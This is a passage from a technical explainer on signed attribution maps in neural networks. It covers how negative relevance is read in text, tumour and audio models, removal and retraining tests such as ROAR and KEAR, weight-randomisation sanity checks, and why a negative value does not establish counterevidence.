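Such a network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's relevance is summed over that list, as a pixel's is over its colour channels. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the method produces a separate set of relevance values for each class. In the sentence "The plot is dull, but the acting is superb", "superb" should be red and "dull" blue if the score is the logit for "very positive". If the score is the logit for "very negative", the colours should be reversed. Blue marks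 words that oppose the chosen class, whether or not they express a negative opinion.

If the score is a probability, even praise can oppose a positive class. The word "decent" might lower the probability of "very positive" by raising that of the milder "positive".

Pooling matters in text too. In "not funny", the network might give "not" a relevance of −3 and "funny" +1 for a positive class. A reader who looks only at single words could take the red "funny" for a mistake, but the phrase sums to −2, which correctly counts against the positive class.

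### Counterevidence in tumour data

Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, treat negative values as counterevidence. Their network distinguishes breast tumours from ovarian tumours using mass spectra, which record how many ions of each mass a tissue sample released. They state that large positive relevance should mark strong evidence for a tumour type, and large negative relevance should mark strong evidence against it. Values near zero should mark parts of the spectrum that play little role.

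The relevance is the gradient times the input, with the tumour type's logit as the score. Zero has a clearer meaning here than in most images, because an input of zero means the instrument detected no ions of that mass. Negative relevance therefore suggests that the presence of those ions lowered the logit. But a missing peak gets zero relevance even if its absence was important evidence, just as a gap in a digit does when the background is zero.

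The training procedure also affects how much counterevidence appears. Etmann and colleagues want the network to rely on a few meaningful peaks instead of differences between laboratories, so they penalise it for large relevance values. The penalty ignores the sign, so it discourages counterevidence as much as support. A map may therefore have few negative peaks because of the penalty, rather than because there are few biological differences that could count against the tumour type. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that only further tests can show whether the remaining peaks are biologically relevant.

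The paper on tumour tissue also treats negative values, shown in blue, as evidence against cancer. Its relevance rules keep both signs only in the final layer, which limits where blue can appear. A region can turn blue by activating a unit that counts against cancer, but not by suppressing one that counts towards it, so a region with no blue may still have counted against the diagnosis.

The paper compared its maps with a pathologist's labels of individual cells, and the maps identified cancer cells well above chance for all three tumour types. However, the test used only positive relevance, so it supports reading red areas as evidence of cancer but provides no evidence about the blue areas.

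### Sounds that point to the wrong answer

*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies signed attribution to models that answer questions about sound recordings, to investigate whether a wrong answer comes from missing the relevant sound or from handling it badly.

The researchers built ten-second scenes from a library of recorded sounds, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred. The yes-or-no questions are about whether a sound occurs, the order in which sounds occur, or how many times a sound occurs. There are four questions for each of the 1,000 original scenes and one for each of the 3,000 altered scenes, or 7,000 in total. The researchers tested five models.

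To explain an answer, they divided the recording into 20 half-second windows and estimated each window's Shapley value for the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, using silence as the baseline. They called an answer grounded if the sound in question received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. A sound that lasts two of the ten seconds would get 20% of the attribution by chance, so the answer would be grounded if that sound got 30%.

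The models correctly answered between 55.0% and 78.4% of the questions about the original scenes. Depending on the model, between 66.6% and 72.5% of wrong answers were grounded. This suggests that the models usually responded to the relevant sound even when they got the answer wrong. The test is fairly lenient, though, because any amount above the average counts as grounded.

The sign makes it possible to separate three kinds of failure.

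| Failure | Attribution on the relevant sound |
|---|---|
| Missed evidence | No higher than its length would predict |
| Misread evidence | High, but pushes towards the wrong answer |
| Evidence not used | High and pushes towards the right answer, but the model answers wrongly |

Morais and colleagues call the first of these target neglect and found it in 26.9% to 30.9% of cases. They report that in another 23.6% to 38.6%, the sound received enough attribution but mostly supported the wrong answer. They call this last kind a failure to integrate evidence. Better sound detection might fix missed evidence, but it would not help a model that already detects the sound and fails to use it.

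The paper defines the sign in two conflicting ways. In the main text, a positive value supports whatever answer the model gave, but in the appendix it always supports "yes". The table shows the appendix's results for the relevant sound, averaged over the five models. Each figure is the sound's share of all positive attribution minus its share of all negative attribution.

| Question type | Correct answer | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
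|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sound occur? | Yes | +0.420 | +0.098 |
| Order of sounds | Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| Order of sounds | No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

The first row gives +0.098 for cases where the sound was present but the models answered "no". The diagnosis depends on what a positive value means. If it means "yes", the sound pushed the models towards the right answer and they did not use it. If it means the model's own answer, the sound pushed them towards "no", so they misread it. The appendix's definition fits the table better, because Morais and colleagues expect negative values when the correct answer is "no".

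Under that definition, the results for order suggest misreading, because the sign pointed towards the wrong answer whenever the models were wrong. The results for whether a sound occurs suggest that the models left evidence unused.

Subtracting shares can also give a different sign from the net contribution. Suppose a recording has a positive total of 10 and a negative total of −1, and the relevant sound contributes +2 and −0.5. Its net contribution is +1.5, so it supports the score. But it has 20% of the positive attribution and 50% of the negative, so the difference in shares is −0.3. The values in the table are therefore weaker evidence than net sums of whether a sound supports or opposes the score.

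Morais and colleagues make no claim about the sign for counting questions. A count depends on all the occurrences of a sound together, so there is no reason to expect each one to push towards the same answer. They also used only about five random orders of the windows per question, which makes individual maps noisy, so they draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions.

### How well people read these maps

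A correct map is only useful if people can learn something from it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 participants with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's result for each. Half of the participants also saw relevance maps of the examples, but not of the photograph itself.

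Those who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, better than either group. The maps did not make participants more confident.

The maps changed what people noticed. Of the features that participants who saw maps thought the network used, 84% were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which a map cannot assign to particular pixels.

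These maps showed negative values, with red for support and blue for opposition. But no group saw an unsigned version of the same maps, so the study cannot show whether the sign helped. A direct test would give half of the participants the signed maps and the other half the absolute values of those maps.

Across all groups, participants correctly predicted only 37% of the cases in which the network missed an object, although opposing regions should be especially useful in these cases. Alqaraawi and colleagues observed that maps of missed objects usually highlighted very little. One reason may be that the network detected little evidence for the object, rather than strong evidence against it, and a map has no obvious place to show missing evidence.

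People may also trust highlights too easily. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants had a model's help in judging whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words increased their trust in the model's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random.

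## Testing whether a negative region really lowers the score

Even a well-drawn map with a full caption can be wrong about the network. The most direct way to check a negative region is to replace it and see whether the score rises. Researchers have also tested attribution methods by retraining networks, randomising their weights, and comparing methods with one another. Most of these tests were not designed to check negative values, and some cannot.

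### A removal test with controls

A removal test for an opposing region has five steps:

1. Write down the score, the class and the outline of the region.
2. Record the score for the original image.
3. Replace the region with baseline values, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and record the score again. If the region opposes the score relative to that baseline, the score rises.
4. Repeat step 3 with other replacements, such as the average colour, a blurred copy of the region, or random values.
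5. Replace many randomly placed regions of the same size and shape in the same ways, and compare the results.

The table shows made-up results for the bird's wing from the earlier pooling example, which had a net attribution of −3.0. There are 100 control regions.

| Replacement | Change in score, wing | Median change, controls | Controls that rose at least as much as the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
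| Black | +0.9 | +0.7 | 31 |
| Average colour | +2.6 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Blurred copy | +2.1 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Random values | +1.8 | −0.9 | 1 |

The last three rows are good evidence that the wing opposes the score. The rise of 0.9 in the first row is not good evidence, because black patches tended to raise the score wherever they fell. Someone who tried only black patches and ran no controls would have mistaken that rise for confirmation.

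Covering part of an image produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on, so the test needs controls. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that this unfamiliarity may itself change the output. How unfamiliar the picture is depends partly on what replaces the covered region. Samek and colleagues used random values because they consider a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. By the same reasoning, a region clearly opposes the score if many different replacements raise it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, instead took patches from a blurred copy of the image, which removes texture but roughly preserves colour.

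If the map came from occlusion, testing a region with the same patch and baseline repeats the original calculation, so the analyst needs a different replacement. Even if the score rises, the region's content may be unrelated to the class, because a network can use some inputs, called suppressor variables, only to cancel noise in others.

To test a method instead of a single region, the analyst can repeat the procedure on many regions and count how often the sign the method assigns matches the sign of the region's measured effect. The overall rate can mislead, because if 80% of regions support the score, a method that marks every region as positive is right 80% of the time. It is better to report separately how often the score rose when the analyst replaced a region marked negative.

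### Removing regions together

Testing one region at a time can miss regions that oppose the prediction. Suppose the score is $5 - \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly two patches show the same marking of a rival class.

| $a$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose two patches show the same marking, and the marking lowers a model's score from 5 to 4 whether it appears in one patch or both. Removing only one patch leaves the score at 4, because the other still shows the marking. Removing both raises it to 5. Each patch has a Shapley value of −½, but an analyst who tested the patches separately would wrongly conclude that both values were errors.

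An input can also oppose the score without receiving a negative attribution. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai and colleagues, uses the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to show how integrated gradients can miss important features. At (1, 1) the score is 0, and with a zero baseline both attributions are 0. But setting either input alone to zero raises the score to 1, so each one opposes the score while the other is present. Setting both to zero leaves the score at 0.

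Testing every combination is rarely practical, because an image divided into 49 regions has 1,176 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Replacing the regions marked negative one after another, starting with the most negative, needs fewer tests. The score at each stage can then be compared with the score when regions are replaced in random order. In the $\max$ example, the score would rise at the second removal. The test can also be run backwards by inserting one region into the baseline image. In the same example, inserting either patch lowers the score from 5 to 4, which reveals the opposition that the other patch had hidden.

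If the score rises when several regions are removed together, that is evidence that the group as a whole lowers the score. It does not show that every region in the group does, because a few strong regions could outweigh the rest.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned joint removal into a general test of attribution methods. A method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $T$ of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

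$$\sum_{i \in T} a_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } T \text{ set to zero})$$

Occlusion of single features satisfies this condition by definition when $n = 1$. When $n$ is the total number of features, the condition is the same as completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compared can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. In the $\max$ example, the condition requires each patch to have an attribution of 0 when $n = 1$, but requires the two attributions to sum to −1 when $n = 2$.

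Since no method can pass exactly, they measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For each input and each value of $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, with $n$ ranging from one feature to about 80% of the input. They then averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each dataset. Occlusion did best with small sets, but its correlation fell as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better predicted the effect of removing many features together.

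Ancona and colleagues conclude that signed methods can identify negative evidence mainly because every method in the comparison had a correlation close to 1 for at least some set sizes. However, a high correlation does not guarantee correct signs. Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −1, and a method gives them 5, 3 and 1. The true totals for the three pairs are 4, 2 and 0, and the method's totals are 8, 6 and 4. The correlation is perfect, even though the method gives the opposing feature a positive value. Adding the same constant to every attribution shifts the totals for all sets of a given size equally, so it does not change the correlation.

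Removing the negative pixels from a handwritten digit raised its score, which is more direct evidence that those pixels had lowered it. The gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly on Inception V3, so users of large image networks should run a removal test even when the map shows clear blue patches.

### An early comparison by region perturbation

Samek and colleagues' comparison of relevance propagation, deconvolution and gradient saliency set the pattern for many later tests. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: the scene datasets SUN397 and MIT Places, and the 2012 ImageNet competition set. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked patches (15.7% of the image) one by one with random values. They repeated this ten times with different random values, and used a random order of patches as the control.

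Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It is the average fall in the score over all stages of the test:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ S(x) - S(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the total number of replacements. If the score starts at 10 and then falls to 8, 7 and 7, the AOPC is (0 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2. Samek and colleagues averaged this over all images.

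Relevance propagation did best on all three datasets, and gradient saliency did worse than a random order on one of them, SUN397. On MIT Places, gradient saliency did better than random, at least at first. Both tests used the same network, which had been trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on SUN397 because those images differ from the training images.

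The two methods differ in more than whether their maps are signed. Relevance propagation takes account of how strongly each unit responded to the image, while a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Relevance propagation also conserves total relevance and sums it over colour channels, whereas the saliency map takes a norm over them. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it doesn't establish that signed maps are better than unsigned ones. To test the effect of sign alone, one would have to rank patches by one set of attributions and then by their absolute values, as Myana and colleagues did with ERIG's weights.

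The test also removes very little of the blue regions, because it removes only the highest-ranked patches. Removing the most negative patches first would test the blue regions. If the negative signs were correct, the score would rise and the AOPC would be negative.

### ROAR and the dispute over negative features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining pixels lacked. The researchers trained five networks for each method at each level of removal.

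In a ROAR test on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, when the removals reached the informative ones. On real images, several popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with integrated gradients did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

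One possible explanation is that the attribution methods are poor. Another is redundancy, since Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is gone. Smoothness may also matter. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that smoothing one method's maps raised its performance to the level of the best methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

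Cai and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes pixels in order from most positive to most negative, so it removes opposing pixels last. These pixels often contain a lot of information about the class, and the retrained network can learn from them.

Their theorem concerns a feature that two classes share but that is better evidence for one of them. Suppose there are three classes with 100 images each, and a marking appears in 60 images of class A, 90 of class B and none of class C. The marking counts towards B and against A, so ROAR removes it from the images of B but leaves it in the images of A.

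| | Images of A with the marking | Images of B with the marking | Share of marked images that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| After removal | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The marking used to be weak evidence about A, and now it identifies A with certainty. Its mutual information with A, which measures how much one reveals about the other, rises from 0.01 to 0.40 bits. According to the theorem, such an increase occurs whenever a feature is negative for one class and stronger evidence for another. Weak positive contributors, described earlier, are one source of such features.

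The theorem does not always hold, because its proof uses an approximation that can fail when there are few classes. If the marking appeared in only 5 images of A and all 100 of B, its presence would almost rule out A. Removing it from B would remove that evidence, and the mutual information with A would fall from 0.17 to 0.03 bits. The mechanism seems more plausible with many classes.

### Keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead

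Cai and colleagues test several alternatives to ROAR. The simplest, |ROAR|, ranks pixels by absolute value, so it removes strong opposing pixels along with strong supporting ones. KEAR (keep and retrain) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so high accuracy is a good result. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) does the same but fine-tunes the original network on part of the data instead of training a new network.

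The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Each figure is an average of five runs. Lower is better for ROAR, and higher is better for KEAR and KAFT.

| Dataset | Test | Random removal | Signed gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | KEAR | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | KAFT | 56.0 | 87.6 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
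| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | KAFT | 42.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| STL-10 | ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| | KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| | KAFT | 33.9 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 42.6 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random removal on every dataset, which reproduces Hooker and colleagues' finding. Under KEAR and KAFT, every method did better than random, and integrated gradients did best throughout. On MNIST, much of the information survived ROAR. A new network still recognised 97% of the digits after the researchers removed the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest.

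Comparing KEAR with ROAR gives some evidence about whether a method assigned the right signs. Cai and colleagues suggest that positive pixels should be more useful to a new network than negative ones, so accuracy should be higher under KEAR than under ROAR. If it is lower, the method may have assigned the wrong signs. For integrated gradients, KEAR's accuracy was higher by 2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 points on the three datasets. For the signed gradient and SmoothGrad, it was higher on MNIST but slightly lower on the other two. This fits the earlier point that a gradient's sign alone does not show whether a pixel supports the score.

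These results do not prove that negative pixels caused ROAR's strange rankings. The best check would compare ROAR with |ROAR| for the same maps on all three datasets, since only the treatment of the sign would change. Cai and colleagues report |ROAR| for one illustrated case, where accuracy was 6% below random removal, as their explanation predicts. They also tested removal by absolute value while retraining only the network's final layer, a further shortcut. At 90% removal with integrated gradients, accuracy was well below that of random removal on MNIST (11.4% compared with 32.9%) but not on CIFAR-10 (19.7% compared with 19.1%).

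KEAR may also make some methods look better than they are. The explained class determines which pixels remain, so their positions may reveal the class even if their original values do not. This could partly explain why a network trained on a tenth of each digit's pixels did as well as one trained on whole digits.

Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and concluded that this did not distinguish well between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed maps with versions of integrated gradients whose signs had been removed, for instance by squaring. For those versions, ROAR was effectively |ROAR|, which made ROAR look better at distinguishing between methods.

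But integrated gradients did poorly on SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the 10% of pixels that the method ranked highest and retraining the final layer gave an accuracy of 9.9%, close to the 8.0% for random pixels. Expected gradients, which averages over many baselines, reached 19.4%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the cause is either long stretches of the path where the gradient is uninformative or cancellation like that in the $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ example.

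Retraining has a more basic drawback when the claim is about a particular network, because ROAR and KEAR measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. A region might contain useful information that the original network ignored, or it might lower the original network's score for reasons that a new network would not share. The removal test with controls is less elegant, but it tests the original network.

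### Randomising the network's weights

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied in a 2018 note that the similarity for that method came from two choices in the analysis.

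Taking absolute values can hide the effect of randomising a model's weights. Suppose three pixels have values of 10, 5 and 1, and the baseline is zero. If their gradients are +1, −1 and +1, multiplying each value by its gradient gives attributions of 10, −5 and 1. If randomising the weights changes the gradients to −1, +1 and −1, the attributions become −10, 5 and −1. Every sign has reversed, but the absolute values are still 10, 5 and 1, the same as the pixel values.

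The other choice was to include black pixels, which receive zero attribution with a black baseline and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation regardless of the values at the other pixels. In a simulation with random positive values, sharing zeros at half the positions raised the correlation above 0.8.

Sundararajan and Taly compared attribution maps of 50 digits before and after randomising the network. With black pixels left out, the correlation between the maps' absolute values fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It did not fall further because both maps multiply the gradient by the same image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. On a map of the digit 8, parts of the strokes changed from positive to negative.

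In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) expanded the experiments and reported results with and without absolute values. They randomised networks one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. The rank correlation stayed high with absolute values, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

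"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a similar result for networks trained on shuffled labels. The signs of the attributions changed, but the shape of the digit was still clearly visible, and the paper warns that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Captum's default display, which shows absolute values, would hide the sign changes that distinguish these networks from ones trained on the true labels.

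Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop relevance propagation, accept that a map should change when the weights do, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. They argue first that adding noise to a method's output can improve its ranking. Structural similarity, one of the usual measures, is close to zero for any two unrelated random maps, so the noisier method appears more sensitive to the weights.

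Binder and colleagues' second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth patch of lake, no set of upper layers can make the patch matter. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by their theorem random weights have only about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group an equal or greater total effect on a unit above. Some networks also have skip connections, which let signals bypass a randomised layer. When they randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar.

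They ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks, replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on tests that randomise the weights, did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of relevance propagation. This is good evidence that removal tests and weight-randomisation tests measure different things, although this removal test, like Samek and colleagues', provides little evidence about opposing regions.

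Other studies also give reasons not to treat the check as conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the data and the task. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that one object determines the label and another does not. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

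Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, and they agree with Sundararajan and Taly that it should use signed values. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports correlations for a new image network. Researchers should state where they take any absolute values, because taking them before comparing the maps hides changes of sign, and taking the absolute value of the correlation would make a completely reversed map look unchanged.

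Even when the check uses signed values, passing it does not show that the signs are right. A method that reversed the sign of every attribution would produce the same correlations between its maps, so it would also pass. Gupta and Arora's competitive maps become almost blank after randomisation, but this does not show that their signs are right either.

### When methods agree on the sign

If an analyst has two maps of the same image, it is natural to ask whether they agree about which regions are negative. Krishna and colleagues defined measures of this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Each measure considers the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions on each map:

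- *Feature agreement* is the fraction of these features that appear on both lists.
- *Sign agreement* is the fraction that appear on both lists with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* is the fraction that appear on both lists with the same sign and in the same position.

The four-region example shows why sign agreement needs its own measure. The contributions are +6, −4, −3 and +2, and the signed gradients are +2, −2, +3 and −1. With $k = 3$, both lists contain A, B and C, so feature agreement is 100%. But the signs match only for A and B, and not for C, an opposing region with a positive gradient, so sign agreement is 67%.

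Sign agreement can be high even when two methods disagree about most of the opposition. If 18 of the top 20 features are positive on both maps and the other two have opposite signs, sign agreement is 90%, even though the maps share no opposing feature. For a claim about opposition, it is more informative to count how many of one method's negative regions the other method also marks as negative. Weak opposition spread over a large area may not reach the top $k$ unless the analyst first pools the pixels into regions.

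Agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that a region lowers the score if the methods do nearly the same calculation. Gradient times input and the basic relevance rule are equivalent on a ReLU network, so they always agree. Two methods can also share a baseline that makes a region look negative, and both signs may reverse with a different baseline. Agreement between integrated gradients and occlusion is stronger evidence, because integrated gradients follows gradients along a path, while occlusion removes the region and measures the change in score.

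Explanation methods can also agree closely because of how the network was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. Methods may agree more on a network trained this way, but their agreement alone does not show that their shared answer is correct.

Before treating a disagreement as an error, the analyst should check that both maps explain the same score with the same baseline. If they do, the disagreement may come from an interaction between regions. In the $\max$ example, occlusion gives both patches zero and Shapley values give both −½. Removing both patches together raises the score, which shows that they do oppose the prediction and that each masked the other's effect when only one was removed.

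## What a negative value does not establish

A removal test can confirm that a region lowers a particular network's score relative to a particular baseline. Even when the attribution is accurate, a negative value does not establish other conclusions that people often draw from it: that increasing the feature would lower the score further, that the region is evidence against the class in the real world, or that the region would oppose the prediction whatever else the image contained.

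### "Increasing this feature would lower the score"

An attribution compares a feature's present value with its baseline value. Increasing the feature moves it beyond its present value, where the score may behave differently. Two models with a single feature show the problem:

$$S_1(x) = |x - 2|, \qquad S_2(x) = 2 - \frac{x}{3}$$

| $x$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (input) | 1 | 1 |
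| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

Both scores fall from 2 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the feature −1 in both models. But increasing the feature to 3.5 raises the first score and lowers the second. Someone who sees only the value −1 has to predict the same direction for both models, so they will be wrong about one. Guessing at random doesn't help, because if they answer "lower" with probability $p$, they are right about the second model with probability $p$ and about the first with probability $1 - p$.

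*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means roughly that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods, meet both conditions. The set of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input can vary without changing the attributions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

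The theorem treats the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and must decide between two claims about the model near the input, such as "increasing this feature raises the score" and "increasing this feature lowers it". Sensitivity is the user's lowest chance of being right among models for which one claim is true, and specificity is the lowest chance among models for which the other is true. Whatever rule the user applies to the attributions,

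$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

Random guessing already gives a total of 1. The two models in the table are a small example, with a total of $p + (1 - p) = 1$.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every network. A user who knows that a network is nearly linear around the input can do better than guess. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen many cases in which interpretability methods failed in practice.

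*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) illustrates why complete methods have this difficulty, using a two-feature function with a small bump in it. The researchers moved the bump around a circle and measured the attributions at one fixed point. The gradient there rose and fell mainly once per circuit, while the attributions from complete methods did so mainly twice, and SHAP's pattern was more complicated still. An attribution at one point can therefore reflect the shape of the function somewhere else, which doesn't show what a small change at that point would do.

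Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. To find out whether brightening a patch by 10% would lower the score, the analyst can make that change and record the new score. This takes one extra run, but it doesn't show what a change of 5% or 30% would do. Questions about many possible changes need more runs. For a very small change, the signed gradient is enough, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't a complete method.

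Later papers disagree about how much the theorem means. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that explain themselves through groups of features, describes it as a result about complex functions with many linear pieces and says it offers no clear next steps. The first point is less reassuring than it sounds, because $|x - 2|$ has only two pieces, and the second overlooks the advice to evaluate the model directly. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that methods must therefore disagree. That is too broad, since the theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that do satisfy two such requirements.

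The value −1 in the example does support a weaker claim, that the feature's present value lowers the score compared with the baseline.

### "This region is evidence against the class"

A model can subtract a feature that is unrelated to the class. Suppose a positive signal means that an image belongs to the class and a negative signal means that it doesn't. The model receives only $x_1$, which is the signal plus noise, and $x_2$, which is the same noise alone. The best score is $x_1 - x_2$, because the noise cancels, leaving the signal. The table shows four equally likely cases, with a baseline of zero.

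| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

In the first row, $x_2$ contributes −2, and a removal test gives the same result, since setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score from 1 to 3. But $x_2$ has the same value in the second row, where the signal is negative. Knowing $x_2$ alone doesn't make either class more likely. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a high $x_2$ is not evidence against the class.

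The sign can also mislead for $x_1$. In the third row, the signal is positive, but $x_1$ contributes −1 because the noise outweighs the signal.

In this example, $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014 in work on interpreting linear models of brain recordings. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of an object seen through haze, and $x_2$ the brightness of a plain background patch seen through the same haze. A network could learn to subtract the background brightness to correct for the haze. The patch could then appear blue on the map even though it is equally common in every class.

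*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the class, a definition that excludes suppressors. The paper tested popular attribution methods on artificial linear data where the important features were known, and many performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the attributions mathematically for a simple classification problem and shows that several methods necessarily give the suppressor a nonzero value when it is correlated with another feature.

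Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Giving $x_2$ a value of zero would hide that the model uses it, which would make the model's scores harder to predict. But zero would be correct for a reader who wants to know about the class. More removal tests cannot decide whether it is a fault, because they measure the model's response, and the model does respond to $x_2$.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that an explanation may lead someone to change a suppressor to get a different decision. In the example, changing $x_2$ would change the score but not the signal.

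### True to the model or true to the data

Whether a Shapley value supports a claim about the model or about the data depends on how the calculation handles absent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares an interventional calculation, which replaces an absent feature with baseline values, and a conditional one, which uses the expected score given the features that are present.

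The two can give $x_2$ opposite signs. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the input is the first row of the table. The interventional contribution of $x_2$ is −2. For the conditional one, the expected score at each stage is:

| Features known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 0.6 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 0 |
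| Both | 1 |

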